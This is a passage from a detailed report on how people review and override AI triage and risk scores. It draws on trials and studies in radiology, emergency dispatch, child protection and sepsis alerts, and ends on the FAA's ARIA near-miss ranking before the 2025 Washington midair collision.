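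Planting extra targets among the items people review makes serious items seem less rare, and can also help estimate how many cases are missed. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for rare letters and added extra targets throughout the task. In an experiment with 32 students, the added targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms.

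The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, 67 students searched for the letters T and O, but the planted targets were always the same letter. The students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that planting draws people's attention to items that resemble the planted ones but doesn't make them search more items. A hospital that planted overdose reports might therefore find more real overdoses but no more unfamiliar equipment faults.

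Planting enough reports could also take a lot of work. It would take about 86 planted reports to raise the share of serious reports among the 9,000 unread ones from 0.06% to 1%, and about 1,000 to raise it to 10%. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that have failed: forcing a delay before people answer, splitting each display into two parts, and showing people which areas they had not yet looked at. Asking people to pick the item most like a target, instead of asking whether a target was present, eliminated the low-prevalence effect. But the effect returned when other researchers then asked whether the chosen item was a target. A safety reviewer could likewise pick the most worrying report in each batch, but would still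 have to decide whether it was serious enough to act on.

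## Randomised trials in working services

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide which patients, calls or working days get a new system, and then compare the results. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference too large to be luck is probably due to the system. Trials in working services also involve professionals handling real cases. But researchers, like auditors, can count a missed case only if someone discovers it.

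### Faster reports but not faster diagnoses

LungIMPACT, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, tested whether moving suspicious chest X-rays up the worklist led to earlier lung cancer diagnosis. It covered X-rays requested by family doctors at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), describes the design. A program called qXR read every X-ray. On randomly chosen weekdays, it immediately alerted staff to any X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that they could report it first. On the other days it sent no alerts, and staff reported X-rays in the usual order.

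On both kinds of day, the radiologist or radiographer writing the report could see the software's output and was free to disagree with it. The trial therefore tested the value of an early alert, not of AI help with reading.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays, 45,987 of them from days with prioritisation. The reporting times in the table come from *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, an announcement by University College London Hospitals, which led the trial.

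| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Lung cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

The differences in the last three rows are small enough to be chance, and cancers were at a similar stage in both groups. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people. The 95% interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter with prioritisation to 16% longer. (The wait for a CT scan looks longer than the wait for a diagnosis because the 13,347 scans were mostly of people who did not have lung cancer.)

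Nick Woznitza, the principal investigator, told UCLH that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". Someone has to tell the patient, book a CT scan, find a clinic appointment and bring the case to a meeting of specialists. NHS guidance says a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours. In the trial, only 477 scans met that limit, and only 172 took place on the same day as the X-ray.

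This explanation is plausible, but the trial could not have detected a small benefit. Even if the whole 13-hour saving had carried through to diagnosis, it would have shortened the 46-day wait by only about 1%, far too little to detect with 558 cancers. The trial does provide evidence against the larger gain its designers hoped for, in which a quick report would lead to a CT scan on the same visit.

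Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI to prioritise X-rays in this setting. The trade news site AuntMinnie reports in *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* that they suggest a flag should instead prompt immediate human review, with follow-up tests if the reviewer agrees. LungIMPACT did not test that arrangement.

### X-rays without a flag

On days with prioritisation, unflagged X-rays stayed in the routine queue, and staff still reported them. Neither the abstract nor the UCLH announcement gives separate reporting times for these X-rays. Queueing models predict that they would wait longer, and the median for all X-rays could have fallen even if they did.

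The times to diagnosis are more reassuring, with no sign that prioritisation lengthened the long waits. The slowest quarter of cancer patients waited at least 90 days with prioritisation and at least 105 without. There could still be a few very long delays that these figures don't show.

The comparison may also overstate the 13-hour saving. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, a study of staff experiences during the trial, reports that the researchers randomised weekdays in blocks within each fortnight. Days with and without prioritisation were therefore close together. Since a typical X-ray waited more than a day for its report, X-rays from both kinds of day were probably in the queue at the same time. A flagged X-ray from Tuesday could have gone ahead of an ordinary one from Monday, which would have lengthened waits in the comparison group.

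The order of the list had little to do with why some cancers were missed at first. The median time to diagnosis was 38 days when the software and the radiologist both judged the X-ray abnormal, and 177 days when both judged it normal. In 53 patients, nearly one in ten of those with cancer, the software flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report did not identify an abnormality. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days.

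Patients were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the reports may not have caused all of the extra delay. Cancers that radiologists overlook may be smaller or cause fewer symptoms, and doctors might have found them late anyway. The researchers still think some of the 53 patients could have been diagnosed earlier, and they call for urgent investigation.

A radiologist would find it hard to learn from these 53 cases alone. The software's findings differed from the radiology reports on 28,261 X-rays, about 530 for each of the 53 cancers. Expert reviewers examined these discrepancies and found something that needed action in 6,750 of them, almost a quarter. This suggests that rereading the X-rays with discrepancies is worthwhile, although the findings that needed action included much more than cancer.

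The expert review did not cover X-rays that both had judged normal. The researchers took diagnoses from an NHS cancer database, so they counted cancers in that group only if doctors later diagnosed them. Any still undiagnosed when data collection ended are missing, so the true median for this group may be longer than 177 days.

### Alerts that dispatchers could ignore

A Copenhagen trial measured more directly what people do with a correct alert. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied a program that analysed emergency calls and estimated, second by second, the chance that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a cut-off, the trial randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers handled the whole call themselves either way. They were told to send an ambulance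 and a doctor's vehicle at once if they accepted an alert, but they could ignore it.

The main comparison covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the program had detected. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without one. These counts are compatible with alerts changing the recognition rate by anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the program typically raised its alert about 20 seconds earlier.

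Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 10-point improvement. But dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of cardiac arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The arrests in this comparison were probably easier than average to recognise, because the program had detected all of them. Across all 1,110 arrests in the calls the program processed, dispatchers recognised only 77.5% and the program 85.0%.

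Dispatchers had good reason to doubt the alerts, since more than four in five were false. If they had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free.

The program missed 15% of the arrests, or about 166. The researchers could count these because Denmark keeps a registry of cardiac arrests, but they randomised only calls that the program flagged as suspected arrests. The missed arrests had no comparison group, so the trial can't show whether the lack of an alert made dispatchers less likely to suspect an arrest, as research on automation bias would suggest.

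Dispatchers could also infer less from the lack of an alert in the trial than they would in ordinary use. It could mean that the program had found nothing to flag, that the researchers were withholding an alert, or that the program was not running, as happened in a quarter of calls. A dispatcher who knew that the program was always on might trust the lack of an alert more.

### One reader or two

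In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which used AI scores to decide whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. After each examination, a computer randomly assigned the woman to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, software scored the mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of women at each score. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

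The radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after they had first looked at the images without the marks. They were told to call back women in the top 1% for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Otherwise, they decided for themselves and could refer difficult cases to a meeting.

In a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, AI-supported screening cut the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that in the full trial they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading.

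Finding more cancers does not prove that fewer went unnoticed. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results for about 106,000 women:

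| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result narrowly met that test, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

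Chance alone would not easily explain the difference in the second row (p = 0.031). But about two-thirds of the difference comes from the extra cancers found at screening, not from the fall in interval cancers. If some of those extra cancers would never have caused illness, the true improvement is smaller than it appears. According to the position paper, this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

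Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of missed cases, because some grow entirely between screenings. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. At that rate, about 20 to 30 of the roughly 93 interval cancers in the standard group were clear misses, so the trial could detect only a large change in their number.

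The women who lost their second reader matter most for judging triage. In earlier tests, the same software gave the top score of 10 to about nine in ten cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. More than half of the interval cancers could therefore be among women whose mammograms only one radiologist read. The displayed marks could have helped radiologists find more cancers among mammograms scored 10, while the loss of a second reader caused them to miss a few among those with lower scores. The overall total can't separate the two effects.

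Lång and colleagues did not run the software on mammograms in the standard group, so they could not identify comparable low-risk women there. Scoring the stored images afterwards could fill this gap. Even then, MASAI would provide no evidence for leaving low-scored mammograms unread, because a radiologist looked at every one.

### A risk score for child-protection teams

The clearest gain for people exposed to harm comes from a field experiment in child protection. In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. They can visit only some, and choose about 30%. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether a risk score was available for each household. They updated their results in February 2026.

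The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. It summarised the family's past contact with the agency, nearly all of which workers could look up themselves, but did not include the new allegation. Teams heard the allegation first and then consulted the score if they wished. Their notes record a score in at least 73% of cases where one was available. They could investigate a family with a low score or decide not to investigate one with a high score.

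Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children through statewide hospital records, whether or not anyone had investigated their families. They could therefore count harm to children whose families the teams had chosen not to investigate, which most studies of triage can't do.

Children in the score group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury (p = 0.068). A difference this large would occur about 7% of the time if the score had no effect. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.10 (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them. When they counted the distinct visits in those categories instead, the total was 13% lower and the evidence was weaker (p = 0.100). Together, the results suggest a real benefit but do not establish it.

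Teams with the score did not investigate more families, or more of the high-scoring ones. They seem to have chosen better within each level of risk, investigating more children who later came to harm and fewer who were in better health. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score gave workers a quick summary of the past, which left them more time to think about what had changed. The discussion notes fit this account, as teams with the score wrote more about family structure and new circumstances.

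The researchers also conclude that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from simulations. The trial could not include a group in which the algorithm made the decisions, for legal and practical reasons.

Grimon and Mills could compare children with similar scores because both groups had scores on file, though only one group's teams could see them. The benefit appeared largest in the top fifth of scores. Among Black children with low scores, teams that saw the score investigated far fewer families than teams that didn't, and the researchers detected no increase in harm. But the whole trial included only 170 Black children, so they could easily have missed a real increase.

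*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which found a different pattern. Supervisors in Northampton County saw a risk score beside the standard records for a random share of 4,752 referrals. Foster-care placements and services increased for children at the highest predicted risk and changed little for others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell. That outcome depends on somebody noticing and reporting the harm. Grimon and Mills, who found no clear change in new referrals, regard it as a noisy measure.

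### Place in the reading order

A ranked worklist also affects when in a session a reviewer reaches each case. If attention fades over the session, the reviewer will be less attentive when reading the cases the AI scored low. An English trial tested the effect of reading order without using AI.

In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) randomised batches of mammograms at 46 screening centres. Two readers examined each batch, typically about 35 women's mammograms, in either the same order or opposite orders. The researchers expected readers to miss more cancers late in a batch. With opposite orders, the mammograms that one reader reached last would be among the first for the other.

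Readers saw every image and could open them out of the order shown on screen. In the opposite-order group, 13% of women's mammograms did not get the planned procedure, often because a reader had opened cases out of turn. The researchers kept these women in the analysis, so the result reflects the effect of the instruction as staff actually followed it.

Among 1,194,147 women, readers found cancer in 0.88% when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2 fewer cancers found per 10,000 women with opposite orders to 4 more, so any effect on detection is small.

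The 2016 results did not include cancers that both readers had missed. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used data from the same trial and added 2,046 cancers detected within three years of screening. The share of cancers that readers found did not fall noticeably as they worked through up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. Readers also sped up and called fewer healthy women back for tests. The share of women they wanted to call back fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th woman.

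This second analysis compares early and late cases within a session, so randomisation does not fully protect it from bias. Its margin of error also includes a fall of about a fifth in the odds of finding a cancer over 200 women. A Norwegian study that the researchers cite did find a small decline of about 5% over the first 100 cases.

The batches were unsorted, so cancer was about as likely in the last mammogram as in the first. The English results suggest that reading a case late in a session does little harm by itself, but they don't show what happens when late cases are also rarely serious, as at the bottom of a ranked list.

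### Could the trials detect harm to low-ranked cases?

The trials differ in whether they could have detected harm to cases with a low score or no flag, which matter most for triage.

| Trial | Main result | Could it detect harm to low-ranked cases? |
|---|---|---|
| LungIMPACT | No clear change in time to diagnosis | Yes, by comparing unflagged cancers on the two kinds of day |
| Copenhagen dispatchers | No clear change in recognition | No, because missed arrests had no comparison group |
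| MASAI | Less reading, with interval cancers within the safety limit | Only as part of the overall total |
| Colorado child protection | Fewer signs of harm in hospital records | Yes, but only if the harm was large |
| Mammogram reading order | No difference in cancers found | No, because nothing ranked the cases |

In LungIMPACT and the Colorado trial, the software scored cases in both groups, so researchers can find the low-scored cases in the comparison group and see how they fared without triage. Recording these hidden scores takes little extra work, and future trials could do it routinely.

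Trials found gains when a score changed how much attention a case got or informed the decision itself, as in MASAI and the child-protection trials. By contrast, LungIMPACT changed only the timing of one step in a long process, and dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial would have recognised most of the flagged cardiac arrests without an alert. This pattern is only suggestive, because there are few trials and their outcomes are so different.

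In all of these trials, people still considered every case, including the lowest-ranked, so the reassuring results don't extend to filters that close cases without anyone seeing them.

Even in a well-designed trial, it would be hard to measure effects on missed cases because there are so few. Suppose the Copenhagen researchers had randomised every call instead of only those that triggered an alert. Over 16 months, the 166 or so arrests that the program missed would have formed two groups of about 83. With groups of that size, researchers can reliably detect only a fall in recognition of about 20 percentage points or more. To detect a fall of 5 points, they would have needed about 16 times as many calls, or more than 20 years' worth.

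## Observational studies of triage systems in use

In an observational study, researchers compare cases handled with and without a triage system, but do not randomly assign cases to either group. Such studies can cover more cases than most trials and can include events that nobody could ethically arrange, such as a fault that shows staff the wrong scores. Their main weakness is confounding, meaning some other difference between the groups may have caused the result.

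### Reporting times for lung clots

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared reporting times before and after a US academic hospital installed software to move scans with a suspected lung clot up the queue. They also entered the hospital's workload into QuCAD, the FDA's queueing model, to see whether it predicted the time saved. The table gives the average minutes from scan to first report for scans that showed a clot.

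| | Before | After | Measured saving (95% interval) | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 |

The software saved little time outside working hours, probably because fewer scans were waiting. This fits the model, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers could not tell from the records how many radiologists were on duty. They ran the model with two to five. The predictions in the table assume three, but the department typically had three or four, and with four the model predicts almost no saving in working hours.

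Thompson and colleagues think this sensitivity to staffing and workload explains why earlier studies disagree. They cite one hospital where reports on clots came 12 minutes sooner and another with no clear change.

The hospital began using the software around the end of 2019, so the "after" period includes the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of scans from inpatients also rose, from 59.8% to 65.5%. A change in daytime staffing could have produced the same pattern as the software.

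The researchers excluded 5,327 of 16,579 scans, almost a third, because the records showed the report as finished before the scan. Staff entered scan times by hand, and a late entry was most likely to cause this error when the report was quick, so the excluded scans probably included many of the fastest reports. The researchers believe this barely affected the comparison, because they applied the same rule to both periods.

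The study did not give separate times for clots the software missed, which would be about one in ten according to the manufacturer's test. But the software flagged only about one in 200 of the examinations these radiologists read, judging by the figures entered into the model, so moving those scans forward would hardly delay the rest. In working hours, the slowest 2.5% of reports on clots took at least 425 minutes before the change and at least 199 afterwards, so there is no sign that missed clots waited much longer.

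### An AI-sorted list with AI-drafted reports

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* reports much larger time savings at a hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week gap, they read the same X-rays in an order set by AI, and software also drafted their reports. The median time spent on each report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. The average time from the start of a reading session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82 minutes.

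The new order cannot explain most of the reduction in reporting time, because even the X-rays rated normal, which went to the back of the list, had reports about 90% sooner. The effect of order is clearer within the second session, where reports on critical X-rays took 42 minutes on average, compared with 82 minutes for all X-rays. Only 28 X-rays were critical, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

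The drafted reports may not explain the rest of the saving either. Each radiologist had about 130 X-rays on average, which would take four to nine hours at two to four minutes each. Yet the average X-ray in the first session was finished almost 15 hours after the session began, so that measurement probably included breaks or other work.

Radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings from 46.7% of X-rays and added one to 3.1%. The researchers interpret this as vigilance. These edits show that the radiologists did not accept every draft, but nobody checked the final reports against an independent standard. The few additions could mean that the software missed little, or that the radiologists did not look much further. They spent a median of 12 seconds on X-rays rated normal.

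### A fault in a child-abuse hotline's scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score at its child-abuse hotline in August 2016. The score ran from 1 to 20 and used public records about the family to predict future harm. If the predicted risk of foster care was high enough, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", and the call worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

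The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some records, so workers had seen incorrect scores for some families, although the errors were often small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk calls before it was introduced and 71% afterwards. But they did not always follow it, investigating 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

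Workers were better at correcting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When a call should have had the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw.

This is rare evidence from real decisions that reviewers can catch ranking errors. But the recalculated score is still only a prediction, so disagreeing with it is not necessarily a mistake. The investigators' findings are more informative. Among the families they visited with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. There is no equivalent information about the families that workers decided not to investigate.

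The recalculation may also exaggerate how well the workers did. Some records changed as cases developed, for example when staff identified a different person as the abuser. An investigation that added worrying details to a family's record could itself have raised the recalculated score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes probably mattered less than the database fault.

The workers apparently did not discover the fault. The tool showed them only a score, and the researchers suggest that they might have noticed the fault if they had also seen the figures used to calculate the score. The software therefore still needed an audit, even though workers made good decisions on individual calls.

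### Reading mammograms tagged as normal

German radiologists had a more explicit reason to read some mammograms less carefully, because software tagged them as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of 461,818 women's mammograms received this tag. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI software.

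When at least one radiologist used the AI triage system, the radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged normal. They therefore sometimes overrode the tag, but read about 7,700 of these mammograms for each cancer they found. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for a mammogram tagged normal and 30 seconds for one with neither a tag nor a warning.

The software also scored the mammograms that both radiologists read without it. Radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 that it classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 when at least one radiologist used the software. The lower rate may mean that the "normal" tag made radiologists less alert, but they referred almost the same share to a meeting of colleagues in both groups (5.2% with the software and 5.1% without). The numbers of cancers are also small enough that chance could explain much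 of the gap.

Selection is another possible explanation. Radiologists could see the tag before choosing which software to use. Some read the "normal" mammograms in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest. If they also switched when a mammogram tagged "normal" looked odd, more of the cancers would end up in the group without AI.

The same problem affects the main result, that radiologists found 17.6% more cancers in the AI group after statistical adjustment. This figure is reliable only if the adjustment removed what Eisemann and colleagues call "severe selection bias".

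The software also warned radiologists when they had cleared a mammogram that it rated highly suspicious. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of 2,233 warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and only later diagnoses will show whether they were right.

### Sepsis alerts in US hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, offers a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it passes a cut-off.

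Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the first version of Epic's model missed 67% of sepsis patients in one evaluation, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Staff still gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed.

The number of alerts could also change quickly. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* reports that daily sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The University of Michigan turned off its alerts in April 2020 after staff complained.

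Some of the first version's apparent accuracy came from rises in the score that were caused by doctors' own test orders and so gave those doctors no new information. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) explains that the score looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that performance on the ranking measure used earlier for ECGs was 87% overall, 63% for predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53%, little better than guessing, for those made before they ordered a blood culture.

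Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. The new version performed better than the first at every site, including when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had acted. To compare sites, they set each site's cut-off to give a recall of 60%.

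| Health system | Cut-off (0–100) | Precision per visit | Alerts per case within 12 hours | Recall if unscored cases count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 | 42% |
| Oregon | 29 | 26% | 26 | 51% |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 22 | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 | 48% |

The last column accounts for patients the researchers excluded. The software gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and 10% to 30% of sepsis patients met the definition in that hour. Staff may well have recognised these patients, but the software could not have helped.

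The cut-offs differ so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. A cut-off chosen on past records may also need to be changed in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when the NHS ran Google's mammography software at 12 sites, researchers had to reset its cut-off because the new cases differed from the old ones.

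Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treated could not count as a missed case. An alert could also prompt the orders that later made it look correct. Sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals adopted the new version, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had already been using alerts from the first version.

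Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided this influence in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* because the software ran silently at their three hospitals. Across 31,951 hospital stays, the software had a recall of 62% and a precision of 14.5%, similar to the results above. When they judged each prediction separately, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

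Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce their number, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the software's score on the ranking measure fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alarm, which then muted the later, correct alert. Muting might do little harm if a nurse examined the patient after the first alert and kept watching, but if she dismissed that alert, she would get no second warning.

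Neither evaluation measured how staff responded. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* gives figures from Yale's hospitals, where Epic's software produced over 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of 2023, or about 460 a day. Staff acknowledged 13% of them. With a replacement tool, nurses completed an assessment for over 90% of flagged patients. AgileMD sells the replacement. Yale also introduced new procedures and tracked whether staff followed them, so the improvement may not be due to a better risk score.

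### What override rates measure

Clinicians can override more than 90% of some medication alerts, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Overriding can become a habit that leads them to dismiss true alerts too. But *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating every override as a sign of fatigue or unsafe care, because the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may have a good reason to disagree.

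*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break these drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37% of the warnings. The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of steadily growing alert fatigue. However, the rate varied widely by specialty, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

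The patient's history made an even larger difference. Clinicians overrode 60% of warnings when the patient had taken such a drug before, but about 4% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that the patient had tolerated the drug, or renewed a familiar prescription without much thought. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know the reasons for the overrides and what happened to the patients.

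A high response rate can be hard to interpret. In *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System (E-MEWS)*, nurses acknowledged more than 99% of 2,643 alerts over two years, but for 52% of the alerts they recorded that a doctor already knew about the problem and that treatment was under way.

### Conditions for correcting a ranking

Reviewers are more likely to correct a ranking when they have information independent of the score. Allegheny's workers heard each call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether workers hired later would do as well.

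People's own information is not always enough, though. In *P-WIN deployment*, staff meetings in a children's intensive care unit identified only 23% of critical events in advance, compared with 73% for the new software. In other settings, clinicians may have the advantage. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* notes that common early-warning scores often detect fewer than 25% of events, and that clinicians often notice subtle signs first.

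Reviewers also need time to use what they know. If checking each sepsis alert took five minutes, staff at the Michigan site would spend almost three hours to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. They would have to take that time from other patients, including those with no alert.

Oversight also depends on workers' authority to override the system, which can be greater in one direction than the other. In Allegheny County, a worker needed approval to reject a mandatory investigation but not to investigate a family with a low score. This made it easier to add an investigation, the more cautious correction, than to reject one.

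Having the authority to override a triage system does not show that staff use it well. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes three emergency departments where nurses could reject the software's suggested urgency rating. After the departments introduced the software, the share of patients rated low urgency rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay was about 16 minutes shorter after adjustment. However, the study was an economic analysis led by an employee of a diagnostics company, and it did not count patients whose urgency was rated too low. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of similar tools, reports that between 2% and 17.2% of patients were rated too low, a range partly due to studies defining the error differently.

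Staff also need the capacity to act on a correction. Allegheny investigated about 45% of eligible calls before and after it introduced the score, probably because it was already investigating as many as its resources allowed. A worker who chose to investigate a low-scoring case may therefore have left less capacity to investigate another family.

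## The 2025 Washington midair collision and the system that ranked near misses

On the evening of January 29, 2025, a passenger jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The FAA already used software to score close encounters between aircraft, and reviewers examined those with the most worrying scores. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), explains in detail why the FAA still did not recognise the danger.

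The jet, PSA Airlines flight 5342, was about to land on runway 33. A helicopter route, Route 4, ran beneath the approach along the river's east bank, with a ceiling of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and the gap was smaller farther out over the river. The FAA had not designed its helicopter routes to keep helicopters and airplanes apart, although three pilots from the Army battalion told investigators they had assumed it had. Controllers relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot who has seen another aircraft agrees to stay clear of it.

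### How ARIA selects encounters

The scoring software is called Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA). MITRE developed it to take over the initial review from the FAA's manual reviewers, who had found 7,000 rule violations in 2017. Only a fraction of those violations were medium or high risk.

ARIA scans radar data for any two aircraft that come within 8.33 nautical miles (15.4 kilometres) of each other horizontally, whatever their altitudes. For each pair, it repeatedly calculates a value based on how far apart they are, the closest they are likely to get and how fast they are closing. An algorithm turns these values into an index from zero to infinity, where lower numbers mean higher risk. If an encounter's risk passes the cut-off, ARIA sends a report to the FAA's quality-assurance reviewers.

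For six months in 2019, FAA staff scored the severity of every event that ARIA identified, and MITRE used these scores to refine the algorithm's ranking. As with models trained on old hospital reports, this can build the reviewers' blind spots into the algorithm. If staff considered it routine for a helicopter to pass close to a jet under visual separation, the tuning could have led ARIA to rank similar encounters as less severe. Neither MITRE nor the NTSB has reported whether this happened.

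The developers had hoped ARIA would find more than rule violations. One MITRE manager explained that if an operation follows the rules but still looks risky, the rule may be ineffective. Route 4 was a good example. ARIA also included aircraft flying under visual flight rules, which earlier reviews had left out.

### No near midair collisions in 874 reports

From June 2022 to May 2025, ARIA sent reviewers 874 reports on the area around the airport, about 24 a month. The reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The FAA uses that term when aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could have collided, or when a pilot reports a collision hazard. Pilots and controllers reported several close calls near the airport during the same period.

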